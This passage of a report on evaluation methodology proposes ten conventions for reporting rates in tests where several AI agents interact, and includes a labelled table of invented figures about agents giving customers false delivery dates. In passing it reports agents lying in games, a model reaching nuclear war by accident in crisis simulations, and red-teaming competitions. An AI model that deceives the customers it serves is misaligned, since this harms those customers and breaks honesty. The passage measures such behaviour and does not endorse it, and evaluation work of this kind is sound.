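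Many authors do not follow these rules. Campbell and colleagues cite a review of 300 cluster trials from 2000 to 2008, only 18% of which reported the correlation. The extension is also written for participants who are people receiving a treatment, and it has no equivalent of an any-agent rate or of an agent's effect on its partner. *CONSORT 2025 checklist of information to include when reporting a randomised trial* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the current general guideline, also includes an item on distinguishing planned analyses from later ones, which would be just as useful for agents.

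Official guidance on AI evaluation covers little of this. AAIMES Network's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international group of government AI institutes, excludes tests of agents, red-teaming and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. The crisis games, fisheries and attack competitions all belong to these categories. In draft guidance, the US standards agency NIST suggests publishing results for each test item. Princeton University researchers support this in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) and ask NIST to add the variation between runs and the worst outcomes. But one item in a multi-agent test may be a whole game, and a result per game does not show which agent failed.

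### Ten proposed conventions

The following conventions are this report's own proposal for evaluations in which several agents interact.

1. Name the event and the unit in the headline sentence. "Agents lied in 30% of cases" could refer to messages, agents or games, while "at least one agent lied in 30% of games" has only one meaning.

2. Give the count with every rate. "20 of 21 games" shows how small the sample is and lets readers calculate an interval. It would also have prevented press reports from applying Payne's 95% to seven scenarios.

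3. Report the per-turn, per-agent and any-agent rates together, because readers cannot derive one from another without further assumptions. If the harm depends on the combination of choices, add the joint outcome. *ETA* (2026), a paper on agents for physical tasks, similarly treats success per run and success per task within several tries as answers to different questions.

4. Give the number of agents and the distribution of game lengths. An average length is not enough. With a constant 5% risk per turn, 100 games of 11 turns have an any-agent rate of 43%. Fifty games of 2 turns and fifty of 20 also average 11 turns, but their any-agent rate is 37% (own arithmetic).

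5. List the excluded runs and the reasons, as Hopewell and colleagues ask for patients who leave a trial. Masters and colleagues compared two programs that used GPT-4o to fix the same 500 software problems. One submitted no fix for 50 problems and the other for 4. The gap between the programs is 15.6 points if missing fixes count as failures and 13.3 points if the evaluator leaves them out.

6. Separate self-play from cross-play, and chosen acts from accidents. Claude Opus 4.5's joint score in the two-player dilemmas fell sharply when only its partners changed, and GPT-5.2 reached full-scale nuclear war only by accident. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) proposes a related distinction between what an agent attempted, what it completed and what complied with the rules.

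7. Give the result for each category beside the pooled result. Readers can then apply weights that match their own situation, and they can see whether a ranking depends on the benchmark's mix.

8. Cluster the uncertainty by game, so that long games do not make a result look more certain than it is. Publish the within-game correlation too, since other evaluators need it to decide how many games to run.

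9. Fix the primary unit before the first run, based on how a failure would cause harm. An evaluator who chooses afterwards can pick the most alarming or the most reassuring rate.

10. Release records that allow others to recompute the rates. *PACE* (2026), a paper on comparing agent teams with single agents, asks for the outcome of every test item or for equivalent paired statistics. Interacting agents need a finer record, with one row for each action that identifies the game, the agent slot, the model and the turn.

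### A completed table

Suppose a delivery company tests four agents that handle one customer's order together. Each agent sends the customer one message per round for up to ten rounds, and the customer leaves after discovering a false delivery date. In some games, all four agents are copies of Model A. In the others, one is Model A and three are copies of Model B, which the company's subcontractors use. The simulation sometimes gives an agent an outdated schedule, so it passes on a false date by accident.

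All figures in the table are invented or calculated from invented figures. The ranges are 95% intervals that treat games as the independent units.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | An agent gives the customer a delivery date that contradicts the agent's own schedule |
| Primary unit, fixed in advance | The game, because one false date can spoil the whole order |
| Size | 100 games, 4 agents per game, 400 agent slots, 3,600 messages |
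| Game lengths | 80 games of 10 rounds, 20 games of 5 rounds |
| Any-agent rate (primary) | 30% (30 of 100 games), 22% to 40% |
| Per-agent rate | 11.5% (46 of 400 slots), 7% to 16% |
| Per-turn rate | 2.0% (72 of 3,600 messages), 1.2% to 2.8% |
| All-agents rate | 1% (1 of 100 games), 0.2% to 5.4% |
| Failing agents per game | One in 19 games, two in 7, three in 3, four in 1 |
| Within-game correlation between agents | 0.23 |
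| Self-play, any-agent rate | 20% (12 of 60 games) |
| Self-play, per-agent rate | Model A 7.5% (18 of 240 slots) |
| Cross-play, any-agent rate | 45% (18 of 40 games) |
| Cross-play, per-agent rates | Model A 10% (4 of 40 slots), Model B 20% (24 of 120 slots) |
| Any-agent rate by category | Routine orders 25% (20 of 80 games), urgent orders 50% (10 of 20 games), category average 37.5% |
| Accidents | 25 further false dates; with them, 41 of 100 games contain a false date |
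| Excluded games | 8 of 108: 5 server crashes and 3 with unreadable messages; 2 of the 8 already contained a chosen false date |
| Records | One row per message: game, type of order, agent slot, model, round, chosen failure, accident |

An exact headline for these results would be "In 30 of 100 simulated orders, at least one of four AI agents gave the customer a delivery date that contradicted its own schedule". It makes clear that the 30% is a share of orders, which a press release might obscure by saying "AI agents lie to customers 30% of the time". It also avoids the word "lie", because the evaluators compared dates and did not test whether the agents intended to deceive anyone.

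The 30% still depends on the mix of games. If the company had run only games with its subcontractors' agents, the figure would have been about 45%. The excluded games matter less, because including them would give a rate between 30% and 35%, depending on how many of the other six would have contained a false date.

Model A failed somewhat more often in cross-play than in self-play, but it had only 40 cross-play slots. With one fewer failure there, its failure rate would have been 7.5% in both settings, so the table is no evidence that Model B made it less honest.

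### Objections to fuller reporting

A leaderboard can sort models by the primary rate and show the other rates in columns beside it, since a table with eighteen rows does not itself rank the models. Raza and colleagues recommend a profile of eight separate dimensions instead of a single score. If a decision requires a summary, they want evaluators to declare and justify the weights before scoring. Readers may still look only at the sorted column, so the choice of primary rate matters a great deal.

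Publishing more rates also gives people more to quote selectively. The delivery company could advertise that 98% of its agents' messages were accurate, while a critic could cite the 50% for urgent orders. The company's claim would be slightly wrong, because the 98% does not account for accidental errors. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that publishing records does not prevent authors from choosing a convenient metric. But authors who publish only one rate may have made the same choice in private, where nobody can check it. Publishing a dated plan that names the primary unit is worthwhile because it lets readers see when a quoted figure uses a different unit, though it will not prevent careless quotation.

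The objection that records may be sensitive is strongest for red-teaming, where the texts of successful attacks could help criminals. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to withhold such details from the public and share them only with developers and trusted bodies. Evaluators should still describe how they built and validated the test. Masters and colleagues likewise allow authors to redact records or restrict access, provided they state what is missing and why.

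Computing a rate doesn't require the text of an attack. The organisers of the later red-teaming competition could publish 271,588 rows, one per attempt, listing the model, the scenario number, the outcome and a code for the attacker. Anyone could then calculate success within ten attempts, or check whether the most skilled people had concentrated on certain models. Readers could not check the judges' classifications without the texts, so an outside auditor would have to read a sample. Attackers might also learn from the rows which model is weakest in each scenario, but the organisers could reduce that risk by delaying publication until developers had fixed the problems.

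### Cheap conventions and expensive ones

Evaluators can follow most of the conventions with data they already have. Naming the unit and giving counts adds a few words. If the software logged every action, a short script can calculate the three rates, the game lengths, the category results and the clustered intervals.

Tests of how agents recover from mistakes often measure whether repeated runs identify the same action as the best one. Two actions that succeed 90% and 80% of the time produce the same agreement as two that succeed 20% and 10% of the time. In *Same Winners, Different Success Rates*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore propose reporting success rates beside the agreement. This would show the difference and require no new data.

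Exclusions and accidents are easy to report only if the software has recorded them. In 31 of the 51 scoring procedures that Masters and colleagues examined, the software dropped failed runs without a visible count. Fixing the primary unit takes almost no effort, but evaluators have to do it before they see the results. Releasing records takes little work for invented delivery orders and more for real attacks, because someone has to remove the sensitive parts.

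Cross-play usually requires new games. Fifteen models have 15 self-play pairings and 105 mixed ones (own arithmetic), so a full test of two-player games would need about eight times as many games as self-play alone. Cobben and colleagues avoided running new games by recombining existing choices, which works only if the players never respond to each other. Measuring how agents behave without accidents also requires separate runs, as does a comparison with a single agent.

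Greater precision also takes more resources. The delivery company would need about 400 games instead of 100 to halve the width of its interval. An evaluator who can run only self-play games can still add "in games between copies of one model" to the headline.
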